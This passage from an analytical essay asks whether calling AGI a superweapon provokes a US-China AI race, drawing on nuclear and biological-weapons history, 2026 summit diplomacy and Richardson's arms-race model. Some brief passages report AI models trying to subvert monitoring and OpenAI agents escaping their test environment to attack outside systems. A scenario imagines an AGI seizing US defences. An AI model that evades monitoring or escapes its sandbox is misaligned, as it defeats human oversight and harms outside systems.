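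Lawfare's contributors object that AI competition has no finish line, since armed forces keep acquiring new capabilities and rivals quickly copy them. Calling AGI a superweapon implies that there is one. If AGI settles the contest for good, any delay in reaching it could be fatal, and a two-month safety test looks reckless.

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) describes another way the prophecy could be self-fulfilling. If fear of falling behind leads Americans to accept less reliable AI in critical infrastructure and defence, adversaries gain more weaknesses to exploit, and the country becomes less safe even if China never speeds up its AI development.

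The framing also makes it harder for Chinese people who want stricter rules to argue for them. The American researcher Samm Sacks was in Shanghai when the White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. A Chinese participant at a meeting there told her that the plan's opening claim of a race for "global dominance" made it very hard to argue for safety guardrails in China. This is one person's account, but it describes a more direct effect on China than most critics have documented. When American opponents of regulation say that China will not slow down, they may weaken the position of Chinese people who want it to.

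Americans who favour talks with China have met a similar response at home. When Senator Bernie Sanders called for international cooperation on AI at a Capitol Hill event with two Chinese scientists, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. Axios reports that Trump and Biden both believed the United States must keep its lead in AI or face a world dominated by China, and it attributes Washington's lack of interest in regulating AI and both parties' silence about lost jobs to that belief.

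### Money and the Genesis Mission

The race story has also helped direct public money. In 2021 a national commission on AI, which Schmidt chaired, warned that China's progress "should concern all Americans" and called for a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, well short of what the commission wanted. Scale AI won a $249 million defence contract in 2022, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion.

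Private developers use the argument too. Kevin O'Leary, a television personality who plans a nine-gigawatt data centre in Utah, told CNN viewers that people who wanted China to take over their democracy should "just stop building data centers". Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative*, an opinion piece, cites his remark alongside a Gallup poll in which 71% of Americans opposed data centres in their area. The writer thinks the industry talks about China because its products are unpopular. The poll doesn't prove that, but it shows why a developer would want an argument that doesn't depend on local benefits.

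On 24 November 2025, Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, a large government project. The order describes America as in a race for global technology dominance in AI, and compares the mission's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. The commission had asked Congress for a Manhattan Project for AGI a year earlier, so a reader in Beijing could easily have concluded that Washington had agreed.

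By contrast, the order itself tells the Department of Energy to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data in one platform and use them to train AI models for research. The fields it names include biotechnology, nuclear energy, critical materials and semiconductors. The department had 270 days to show that the platform worked on at least one scientific problem. The order does not mention AGI. It did not itself provide new money, and officials were to begin by listing the computers and data the government already had. In that respect the mission resembles SK-1000, the Soviet programme that put existing space projects under a new heading after Reagan's speech.

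The race language probably made it easier to win attention and budgets for what was mostly a scientific computing programme. It also gave foreign governments a misleading picture of that programme. A Chinese analyst who read the whole order would find something close to China's own AI Plus plan, applied to laboratories instead of factories. But an analyst who saw only the comparison with the Manhattan Project could cite an official American document to support the view that the United States was racing to build a weapon.

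### Sincere belief and secret evidence

Companies had products to sell, but many of the officials who listened to them seem to have believed in the race. In January 2025 Axios reporters wrote that "every background conversation" with Biden's senior officials had come back to China. According to Lu, they also reported that the administration had calculated every move to keep China from getting ahead in AI. Officials who used the argument only for show would have had little reason to repeat it in private.

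Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, also took the possibility seriously in private. In 2022, when the first chip controls were introduced, he organised an exercise in the White House Situation Room on how an AI arms race with China might develop. According to Briefly's news digest *Did America just lose the AI race to China?*, the scenarios ranged from trade wars to real wars and possibly the arrival of AGI. If that account is right, some of the people who made the controls were thinking about AGI, although the official reasons were military. Lu cites a WIRED report that traces the work on the controls to several officials, including Jason Matheny, who once researched existential risk at Oxford. This somewhat supports the similar claim in The Cairo Review. The controls also cost Nvidia and other American companies a great deal of business, which is hard to explain if the motive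 was industry profit.

Officials may have known things their critics did not. In its *2025 Annual Report to Congress*, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission wrote that it had received classified briefings from the military, intelligence agencies, and others. If the previous year's commissioners relied on similar briefings, they could not have published the details, so Lovely's search of the published report would have missed them.

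Intelligence agencies often publish a judgement without revealing its sources. In their public threat assessment of March 2025, they judged that China had a national strategy to displace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030. This is close to the goal Beijing published in 2017, and it isn't a claim that China was racing to AGI. In contrary public testimony, Chan told a House committee that Chinese laboratories were concentrating on efficiency and uses in the physical world, partly because they lacked chips and capital.

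Biden's officials tightened the chip controls, but Trump, with access to the same agencies, allowed Nvidia to sell China a much better chip than before. Strong secret evidence of a Chinese AGI programme, if it existed, should have made the sale harder to justify. But it might not have stopped Trump, because advisers who doubted that anyone would build AGI soon would not have worried much about a Chinese attempt.

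Secret evidence can mislead sincere officials. The analysts who overestimated Soviet missiles in the late 1950s had classified reports too. A sincere prophecy can also fulfill itself. In Merton's example, depositors ruin a sound bank because they sincerely believe it is about to fail.

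## The case that rivals would race anyway

Defenders of the superweapon framing can reply that AGI is unlike Merton's bank, which was sound until the rumour began, because Chinese companies and the Chinese government would have pursued AGI whatever Americans said. On this view the framing does little harm and may help Americans prepare. The case rests on profit, distrust between states, what rivals can see for themselves, and the duty to warn one's own side.

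Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis in early 2025, split the argument for an American race into four claims: that an AI could give one superpower a decisive strategic advantage, that American dominance would be good for America, that the United States could build such an AI soon enough to justify the investment, and that trying is its best bet even if rivals respond in kind. The last claim is the hardest to defend, and advocates usually avoid it by saying that China would race regardless, in which case provoking it would do no harm. If China would not, they have to show that the race is worth running even after accounting for China's reaction.

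### Profit

Companies would build better AI for the money alone. Anthropic reported revenue of $17.0 billion for the third quarter of 2026, more than twelve times its revenue a year earlier. OpenAI's revenue was about $10 billion, nearly three times as much as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). The two companies count revenue differently.

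Chinese companies have the same motive. Alibaba's revenue from AI cloud and computing services rose 53% in the same quarter, and its capital spending rose 60% to 50.5 billion yuan, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba tops revenue estimates on AI cloud growth*. Tencent spent 81.4 billion yuan (about $11 billion), more than in the whole of 2025, according to City News Service's *As the Cost of Building AI Soars*. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has discussed AI computing as an ordinary business investment, saying he expects to recover the money within three years, according to 饶 (2026), *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*.

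Some founders want AGI for reasons of their own. Liang Wenfeng set up DeepSeek in May 2023 with people from High-Flyer, his hedge fund. In an interview that month, 暗涌Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), he called AGI probably one of the hardest things his team could attempt next. That was a year before Aschenbrenner's essays. In July 2024 Liang said "our destination is AGI" to explain why DeepSeek designed new model structures when most Chinese companies copied Meta's. He also said that money had never been his problem, but the bans on advanced chips were. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, which includes the translated interview, notes that the company's mission statement is about curiosity and mentions neither competition nor the stakes for humanity. A week after R1 came out, the state broadcaster CGTN (2025) also described DeepSeek to foreign readers as a venture for long-term, curiosity-driven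 research.

Critics can answer that current profits do not pay for the current pace of AI development. OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in a quarter when its revenue was $10 billion, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that the company's annualised revenue then stayed at about $50 billion from the end of September to the end of November. Alibaba and Tencent spent more cash than they brought in. Investors cover such shortfalls because they expect enormous income later, and talk about AGI helps create that expectation. Lawfare noted at the time that Aschenbrenner was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on his thesis.

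This answer is only half convincing. According to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*, the company's prospectus for its stock market listing effectively put the market for its products at $40 trillion, based on the estimated value of the work that the world's knowledge workers did in 2025. An investor who believes that AI will do much of the work of lawyers and programmers has reason enough to pay for it, whatever they think of its military uses.

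The better answer is that investors are setting the pace, and they can change their minds. Some have. Shares in two Chinese model developers, MiniMax and Z.AI, fell to about a tenth of their highs, and Anthropic's fell below their offer price within days of its listing. Wu said in November that changing rules on computing power might lead Alibaba to cut its long-term building plans, though he still expected to invest most heavily in 2027 and early 2028. A government convinced that coming second meant subjugation would hardly leave the pace to shareholders. The national AI fund that Beijing registered in January 2025 holds about 60 billion yuan, less than Tencent spent in one quarter. Beijing has other ways to help, including cheap loans, but these sums do not look like the spending of a state that thinks its survival depends on winning.

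### Distrust between states

The political scientist John Mearsheimer's theory of offensive realism, set out in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), gives a reason to expect a race even without profits. No world government protects states from one another. Great powers can do each other serious harm, and none can be certain what another intends, now or in twenty years. A state that wants above all to survive is therefore safest when it is the strongest, and will take large advantages over its rivals when the sacrifices required are acceptable. Unlike the deterrence model, offensive realism doesn't require an ambitious rival, because it predicts that frightened and greedy states will behave in much the same way.

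In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner granted that Beijing had not yet woken up to AGI, but thought it would have a clear way to compete once it did. Chinese factories could already make AI chips that were perhaps two or three times worse for the money than Nvidia's, which he thought a rich state could tolerate. China had added about as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total, so it could outbuild American data centres. It could also steal the algorithms it lacked. He compared writing China off to writing off Google when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Google seemed far behind then but was competing seriously a year and a half later.

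He also thought hopes for a safety treaty were "fanciful", because a government that believes in AGI strongly enough to fear an accident also believes in it strongly enough to fear being months behind. He argued that the nuclear cuts of the 1980s were stable because each superpower kept thousands of weapons and neither could gain much by cheating. If a few months' lead in AI is decisive, a government could gain far more by cheating on an AI treaty.

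The weakness of this argument is that distrust between states hardly varies. It was there in 2014, when Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, and when Stalin had the British report on the bomb and did little about it for a year. Distrust that was present all along cannot by itself explain why a state starts a crash programme in one year and not in another. Offensive realism describes what a state does with an opportunity it recognises, but explains much less about how its leaders come to recognise one. Aschenbrenner's phrase "if and when the CCP wakes up to AGI" is consistent with his critics' worry that essays like his might help to wake it.

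He would answer that the technology will do this without him. His list of alarms included trillion-dollar computing clusters and companies worth $10 trillion, and some of these have begun to appear. Anthropic alone has committed to spend close to $800 billion over the coming decade, according to The Irish Times' *AI firm Anthropic begins countdown to IPO with prospectus filing* (2026), although investors valued the company at around $1.5 trillion, well below $10 trillion. Beijing has reportedly pressed companies to match Mythos, but it has not announced an AGI project. His forecast could still come true, but the evidence so far is consistent with Beijing reacting to particular models.

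To race, a realist state also has to expect the gains to outweigh the losses, and Mateusz doubts that they would. He points out that the United States was far stronger than its enemies in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still could not impose the governments it wanted. If AI made America much more powerful than China but not dominant, the race could leave both in a standoff like the Cold War, but with worse weapons. Leaders who expected that would have less reason to race, however little they trusted each other.

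The same reasoning can even lead a writer to both conclusions. Ye's student paper *On War* (2024) used Clausewitz and the security dilemma to argue that an AI arms race was likely and already under way. Near the end, she conceded that American talk of cutting ties with China "could be the cause, not the response, of the arms race". Distrust would produce the same race whoever began it, so the theory cannot be used to tell whether Americans did.

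### What a rival can see for itself

Rivals can learn about AI more directly by trying it, as anyone can, than by listening to speeches about it. Ye notes that DeepSeek reproduced key parts of OpenAI's newest model about two months after OpenAI released it in 2024. DeepSeek's engineers needed to know that such a model could be built, and OpenAI had shown them that it could.

Company accounts are public too. Anthropic's prospectus runs to nearly 240,000 words and covers the company's spending, its dependence on a few large customers, and cases in which its models tried to subvert monitoring. The company also warned investors that AI could "destabilize the geopolitical order". American law lets investors sue over a misleading prospectus, so it is far better evidence than a president's slogan. A Chinese analyst can judge how seriously an American company takes AGI by reading what it has promised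 to spend.

Developers can even arrive at part of the superweapon argument through their own work. In July 2026 a transcript of a four-hour meeting between Liang and his investors began to circulate. The Low Down, a newsletter on Asian technology, translated parts of it and cautions that Liang has not confirmed it. In the transcript he says that the first priority for DeepSeek's next model should be to help the company build the one after it, and that this is the fastest route to AGI. He expects no single critical point, but thinks progress may stop being linear as AI speeds up AI research. That is a mild version of the intelligence explosion, and he could have reached it by watching his own staff use their models.

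He does not say that the first country to get there will rule the others. Users can see what a model does today, but the superweapon framing is a claim about how some later model would change the balance of power. People can agree on the test results and disagree completely about that claim. In *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article for the Marine Corps University Press, Zweibelson (2026) describes how rival camps interpret the same scores. Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's xAI, had scored 44.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge. Those whom Zweibelson calls "boomers" think such scores prove little about AGI, while others think they show that it is close.

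The blogger Scott Alexander thinks Chinese officials have mostly drawn the sceptical conclusion. His Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes their strategy as "fast follow". They expect to need about ten years to catch up in chips, accept that their models will trail by a year or two in the meantime, and hope to win by putting AI into factories, robots and drones faster than Americans do. Alexander argues that nobody who believed in superintelligence would be so relaxed about a two-year gap. He relied largely on private conversations, and he makes an exception for Liang. But if he is broadly right, Chinese officials have seen what Americans have seen without concluding that the winner takes all, so American rhetoric could still persuade them that it does.

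This limits the visibility argument but doesn't defeat it, because Beijing needed no theory of dominance to be alarmed by Mythos. But the argument will weaken as companies withhold their best models.

### The duty to warn

If AGI will be decisive, a government that keeps quiet about it leaves its own side unprepared, while its rival can still see the technology. Zweibelson, who reasons this way, calls AI the greatest weapon humans will ever make and wants officers to explain to policymakers that older strategic ideas are inadequate for it. Aschenbrenner makes a more practical version of the argument, about security. He thought American laboratories were so poorly guarded that China could steal the algorithms or the finished AGI. Executives are unlikely to pay for serious protection until someone persuades them that their work is worth stealing.

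The strength of this argument depends mostly on the others. Suppose officials think there is a 30% chance that AGI is decisive, and that a public warning would be worth 10 to their country if it is. The warning is then worth 3 on average. Suppose it would also do harm of 10 if it pushed a rival into a race that the rival would otherwise have avoided. Warning is worthwhile as long as the chance of that is below 30%. Officials who are sure that the rival would race anyway put that chance at zero, so they would always warn.

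Warnings can be given in secret, as when the MAUD Committee told the British government that the atomic bomb would be decisive. Today, anything that needs money from Congress or cooperation from many companies would also require some public warning. But a public warning can describe the danger without promising supremacy to the winner. For example, the case for guarding models against theft is just as strong if AGI is merely dangerous in the wrong hands.

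Zweibelson's own opening scenario is a warning that only weakly supports the call to win. In it, OpenAI announces AGI in late 2026 and China follows in 2027, partly by theft. Both countries prosper until 2030, when the American AGI takes control of US defences. The Chinese AGI responds within twelve hours, and the two systems destroy each other and nearly all advanced technology. An officer who read this would want to prepare, but might not conclude that being first mattered most.

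### Building and racing

These four arguments mostly show that China would build advanced AI anyway. Whether it would race, at the present speed and with little regard for safety, is a separate question. People who say "China would do it anyway" often show that China would build advanced AI, then argue as if they had shown that it would race.

In the earlier example, a government spends 10 units on AI with no rival, 13 once it sees what a rival is building, and 15 once it also hears the rival's declaration. Profit explains much of the 10, and seeing the rival's work explains the rise to 13. Distrust might explain the last 2, but only if leaders would have thought AGI decisive without being told.

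Liang is the clearest example of building AGI without seeming to race for it. He put up 40% of DeepSeek's 50-billion-yuan funding round himself. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that his staff have no performance targets, and reports that managers set their work for only about half the day. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, an analysis of the leaked minutes, concludes that he "doesn't sound like he is racing against time". DeepSeek therefore supports both the American claim that the Chinese want AGI and the critics' claim that wanting AGI does not make a company frantic. Both claims need qualifying, because Liang is short of chips and had reason to sound calm while asking investors for patience.

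A shorter timetable matters most for safety. Suppose a Chinese company left alone would reach AGI in eight years and spend the last year testing, but fear of America cut this to five years with two months of testing. The hawk who said the company would build AGI either way would be right, and so would the critic who said that frightening it would make the result more dangerous.

Alexander's essay contains a version of the same distinction, in an argument he rejects. Supporters of chip sales to China say that making its own chips is about the country's fifth priority, and that too large an American lead could make it the first. Alexander finds this too clever as a reason to sell chips, but the argument describes the two questions quite well, since a state will eventually pursue its fifth priority and will sacrifice other things for its first.

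Separating the questions also weakens the argument that America must do without safety rules because China would build AGI anyway. Alexander estimates that the disclosure and testing required by recent American bills would add 1 or 2% to the cost of training a model. Under those rules, a company able to train a model ten times as large as China's best could still train one about 9.8 times as large. But his estimate doesn't include a pause, and Aschenbrenner thought Americans might need to stop for something like six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion. Chinese models are now months behind, so such a pause could use up the whole American lead, and China's speed would then matter a great deal.

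Aschenbrenner and his critics agree, more than either side usually admits, that fear of a rival produces recklessness. He wrote that in a tight race, fear of China's intelligence explosion would make Americans race "no holds barred" through their own. His remedy is a lead of about two years, which would give Americans time to be careful, while his critics' remedy is to say and do less that frightens the rival.

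Neither remedy addresses haste that has nothing to do with China. In September 2026, Amodei asked the whole industry to slow the release of new capabilities, and Anthropic then released Opus 5.5 to keep pace with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs* (2026). Some of the speed that critics blame on the superweapon framing therefore comes from competition between American companies, which would exist even if China had no AI industry.

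A calm developer may still be careless about safety. According to ChinaTalk, the dangers of AGI never came up in the four hours Liang spent with his investors. If that is typical of DeepSeek, gentler American language might make the company less hurried, but it would not lead it to test its models more thoroughly.

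## When the same framing leads to restraint

DeepSeek's founder could talk to investors for four hours without mentioning the dangers of AGI, so his company is unlikely to ask for a treaty on it. Calling AGI a superweapon might change such people's minds, because it presents AGI as a danger to everyone, including the country that builds it, which is a reason for rivals to hold back together. The same framing also presents AGI as a prize that makes its owner dominant, which is a reason to race.

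A speaker can't easily warn that AGI is dangerous without also suggesting that it is worth having, since the power that would make it valuable would also make it dangerous if it escaped control. In the stag hunt described earlier, if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, mutual restraint beats racing alone once the risk of losing control passes 10%. If a warning raises a leader's estimate of that risk from 5% to 20%, he would prefer mutual restraint. But if the same warning also persuades him that winning is worth three times as much, the threshold rises to 25% and he still prefers to race.

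### Threats to the nation and threats to humanity

Securitisation is when a speaker with some authority declares that something valuable, usually the state, will perish unless the government breaks its normal rules. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in a 1998 book, and they held that the attempt succeeds only if the audience accepts it. The call for an American Manhattan Project for AGI is a good example.

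Buzan and Wæver later used "macrosecuritisation" for claims on a larger scale, including those in which all of humanity is under threat. Campaigners against nuclear weapons and climate change have made such claims, and *Chinese Macrosecuritization* examines how China has aligned itself with those claims. A warning that AGI would be dangerous in Chinese hands is ordinary securitisation, even if the speaker mentions the fate of the world. It becomes macrosecuritisation only if the speaker claims that AGI would be dangerous in anyone's hands, including their own.

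The political scientist Nathan Sears studied why great powers seldom act on claims that humanity is in danger. *Existential security* (Sears, 2020) proposed a security policy that would protect humankind over many generations, partly through mutual restraint. He presented his theory of "macrosecuritisation failure" at a conference in Montréal in 2023, as a colleague recalls in Global Policy's *Two meetings*. Sears thought that great powers act against a danger to humanity only when they agree on it, and that rivalry usually prevents this because leaders start to treat the danger as a matter of national security. A leader could, for instance, call the atomic bomb a threat to civilisation and also a reason to stay ahead of Moscow.

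Some people don't want such claims to succeed. *Existential security* (Hobson and Corry, 2023) asks in its full title whether the policy would safeguard humanity or globalise power. Whoever speaks for humanity may claim exceptional powers over everyone else, and Chinese newspapers have a similar suspicion about American safety proposals.

Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, thinks nuclear powers are unwilling to disarm partly because of ontological security, a state's psychological need for a stable sense of what it is. A government that has told its voters for years that it must win the AI race may find it similarly hard to stop racing.

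Matthew Rendall, lead writer of the October 2026 paper on the triple risk of an AI race, built on Sears's work in a journal article, *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026). He summarises it in *My new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*. When the atomic bomb was new, people disagreed about whether it threatened humanity's existence or required extraordinary measures. Scientists and many politicians called for international control, but Truman was only half persuaded and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time the danger was widely accepted, armed forces and alliances depended on nuclear weapons, which had become hard to get rid of.

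Rendall's other explanation is that nuclear weapons seem to make major wars rarer while making the next one far worse. The risk in any single year looks low, and most of the harm would fall on other countries and later generations. He cites surveys in which many Americans and Russians said nuclear war had a sizeable chance of killing them, but most did not list it among their country's biggest problems.

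Rendall thinks the same could happen with AI if each stronger model brings a profit and only a small additional risk. This depends on the danger building up gradually. Some people think the danger will be over once developers have aligned a superintelligence with human wishes, but he doubts that alignment would be so clear-cut or would stay solved.

### The Baruch Plan

In January 1946 the United Nations created an Atomic Energy Commission, with the support of both the United States and the Soviet Union. Dean Acheson, then under-secretary of state, led the committee that prepared the American position. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, headed its group of consultants, which included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer.

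The Acheson-Lilienthal report, released in March, argued that inspectors alone could not prevent a race, because governments running their own uranium mines and enrichment plants would always be tempted to cheat. It proposed that an international authority own or control the mines and the dangerous plants, while countries kept the harmless work, such as medical research. The authority would spread its plants among many countries. If one government seized those on its territory, the others would know at once and would have perhaps a year before that government could make bombs.

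Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan. "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead," Baruch told the commission on 14 June. He kept the plan's international authority but added swift punishment for violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the controls were working.

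Five days later Andrei Gromyko of the Soviet Union, which had no atomic bombs, proposed the reverse order. Countries would ban the bomb and destroy all existing ones within three months, then work out controls. On 1 July, with the talks under way, the United States tested an atomic bomb on a fleet of old warships at Bikini Atoll. At the end of December ten of the commission's twelve members voted for the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Moscow could still veto the plan in the Security Council, and the talks produced no agreement.

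Both governments talked about saving humanity, but each wanted the other to take the first risk. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its mines and plants while the Americans still had bombs. Gromyko's would have required the Americans to give up their bombs before anyone could check what the Soviets were doing. A better order of steps might have brought the two sides closer, although Holloway doubts that Stalin would have accepted any terms.

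### The Biological Weapons Convention

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons, saying that mankind already carried "too many of the seeds of its own destruction". He then had the American stockpile destroyed without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons, opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and came into force in 1975. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union joined.

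Nixon gave up little by renouncing biological weapons. His advisers considered them slow and unreliable on a battlefield, and the United States could already deter attacks with nuclear weapons. Biological weapons were also cheap, so developing them further might mainly have shown poorer countries how to threaten richer ones. Warnings about the danger prevailed because the Americans had largely stopped believing the weapons were worth having.

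Soon after signing the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, the Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme, using Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian drug organisation, as cover. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on tainted meat. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed.

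The convention had no inspectors. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who later moved to the United States, wrote that he had believed the Americans were cheating too, until he toured their former sites in December 1991. Inspections might have caught the Soviets, and might also have removed one of the reasons Soviet scientists gave themselves for carrying on.

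The convention was still a partial success. It turned Nixon's renunciation into a treaty obligation for his successors, and no government now openly claims a right to biological weapons.

### Three summits in 2026

American and Chinese officials had discussed AI before Trump returned to office. They met in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

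Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) leads with an agreement to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Fudan University (2026) argued that the meeting had helped move AI into a more pragmatic strategic dialogue, while specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were uncertain about the promise of the new channels. In July, Reuters reported plans for an official AI dialogue, according to Asia Times (2026). Chinese commentators said Washington wanted one because it feared Beijing was gaining an advantage.

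Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. The Korea Times' *Trump hails 'truly great friendship' with Xi* (2026) reports that on the 24th Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same. Xi said the rivalry should be a race in which each side catches up with the other, not a wrestling match with a winner and a loser. Xinhua's *Xi-Trump summit provides new strategic guidance for China-U.S. ties* (2026) reports that he also asked the two countries not to guard against each other in AI.

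The United States and China published separate lists of what they had agreed. Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reproduces the American wording, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese wording.

| Subject | American record | Chinese record |
|---|---|---|
| Talks on risks and benefits | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
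| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel for incidents | Agreed | Agreed |
| The term "super intelligence" | Both leaders agreed to use it | Not on the list |

When reporters asked about the term, China's foreign ministry said it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. This neither confirmed nor denied the American account. Beijing was apparently willing to discuss risks but not to adopt a word that suits the superweapon framing.

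The channel, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had worked on in the talks before the summit, is the most concrete result. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough to use it or what each side would have to tell the other. According to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, Bessent suggested the dialogue might cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to groups outside government. In the same report, Chinese spokesman Guo Jiakun welcomed the dialogue but wanted the United Nations to play the central role in governing AI.

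Trump rejected that idea on 19 November at the summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. Daily Sabah reports that he called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had some bad elements that needed careful management, and that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". He met Xi later that day. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which relies on Xinhua, reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control.

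The strongest claims about the meeting came from spoken remarks by Bessent and Trump. On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. The same day Trump told reporters that super intelligence might be "too super", so he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of what the guardrails would contain, their timing, or how they would apply to the two countries.

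Trump could support joint guardrails and oppose globalist regulation without contradicting himself, because a deal between two leaders creates no international body and leaves each free to withdraw. The 1946 plans went much further and would have given an international authority control of the dangerous nuclear plants in every country.

The Shenzhen summit produced one written declaration about a weapon. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Trump takes the opposite view of AI, and said "Whoever wins SI wins" at his press conference the next day.

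### When the danger counts for more

The danger message has worked when governments had little to give up. In 1969 Nixon gave up weapons he did not expect to use, whereas in 1946 the Americans had the bomb and Stalin was determined to get it. The 2026 promises fit this pattern. Neither government wants a runaway AI agent, a terrorist with a new germ or a war started by a machine, so agreeing to prevent them is easy. None of the promises limits how capable a model either country may build. *Apocalyptic imaginaries*, a study of how people talk about military AI and nuclear weapons, similarly found that governance increasingly favours risk management and non-proliferation over disarmament or preventive bans.

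Leaders also have to believe that the danger would reach them even if they won. They have more reason to believe this in late 2026 than they did when Aschenbrenner wrote. OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environment and attacked outside systems, and KJZZ reports that a growing number of technology outages in the United States had led Trump to replace the White House cyber director. Alexandr Wang, one of the three writers who proposed MAIM, wrote in an essay on 22 November that it was hard to imagine humans keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, responded by calling for a ban. But Bessent concluded that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

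Rivals also need a way to detect cheating, or a reason not to worry about it. No inspections check whether countries keep their promise to involve humans in military decisions, and a commander who approved a machine's advice within seconds would arguably be keeping it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese army wants AI to help it decide faster than its opponents, and that commanders under pressure could come to rely on machines unless governments set clear limits. If each side suspected the other of automating its decisions, it could use that suspicion to excuse doing the same, as Biopreparat's scientists did.

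An agreement is harder still if it appears to preserve one side's lead. The new American rule on advanced chip access took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). Cui Fan, a Chinese trade scholar quoted by Global Times, thinks Washington wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. The Soviet Union saw Baruch's plan in much the same way. China is better placed to bargain than the Soviet Union was in 1946, because it already has strong models and might accept limits that left it a few months behind. It is less likely to accept them while Washington is trying to widen the gap.

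## How to test whether framing causes a response

Whether Beijing would accept limits on AI depends partly on how much of its AI effort is a response to America. Researchers have counted how often the press describes AI as a race, tested how American voters react to such talk, and watched people act out a race in war games. None of this work isolates the effect of the superweapon framing on a rival government. An old model of arms races clarifies what a study would have to measure.

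### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker, began writing equations for the causes of war while serving in an ambulance unit during the First World War. His arms race model describes how the arms of two countries, x and y, change over time. If the countries are identical, the equations are

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = kx − ay + g

In Richardson's model, a country builds arms faster the more its rival has (k, the reaction) and more slowly the more it already has, because arms are a burden (a). Part of its building rate does not depend on the rival's arms (g). Richardson thought of g as a grievance against the other country, but for AI it can include profit and national ambition.

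The levels stop changing when both rates are zero. Identical countries then have equal arms, so 0 = kx − ax + g, and each settles at

x = g / (a − k).

For example, suppose a = 0.5 and g = 1. If the countries ignore each other (k = 0), each settles at 2, which is what it builds for its own reasons, so only the amount above 2 counts as a race. Each settles at 5 if k is 0.3, and at 10 if k is 0.4. If k is 0.5 or more, there is no steady level, and both keep building faster.

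Critics of the superweapon framing are in effect claiming that a declaration raises the rival's k or g. The harm depends on how high k already is. Raising k by 0.1 takes countries that ignored each other (a k of 0) from 2 to 2.5, but it takes countries with a k of 0.3 from 5 to 10. The same speech could therefore do much more harm between states that already watch each other closely than between indifferent ones.

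"They would race anyway" can mean that g is large, so China would build a lot even if America did nothing. It can also mean that k is large but speeches do not change it, because China reacts to American models and data centres rather than to American talk. Ending the superweapon talk would not slow China in either case, but a real American slowdown would have some effect in the second.

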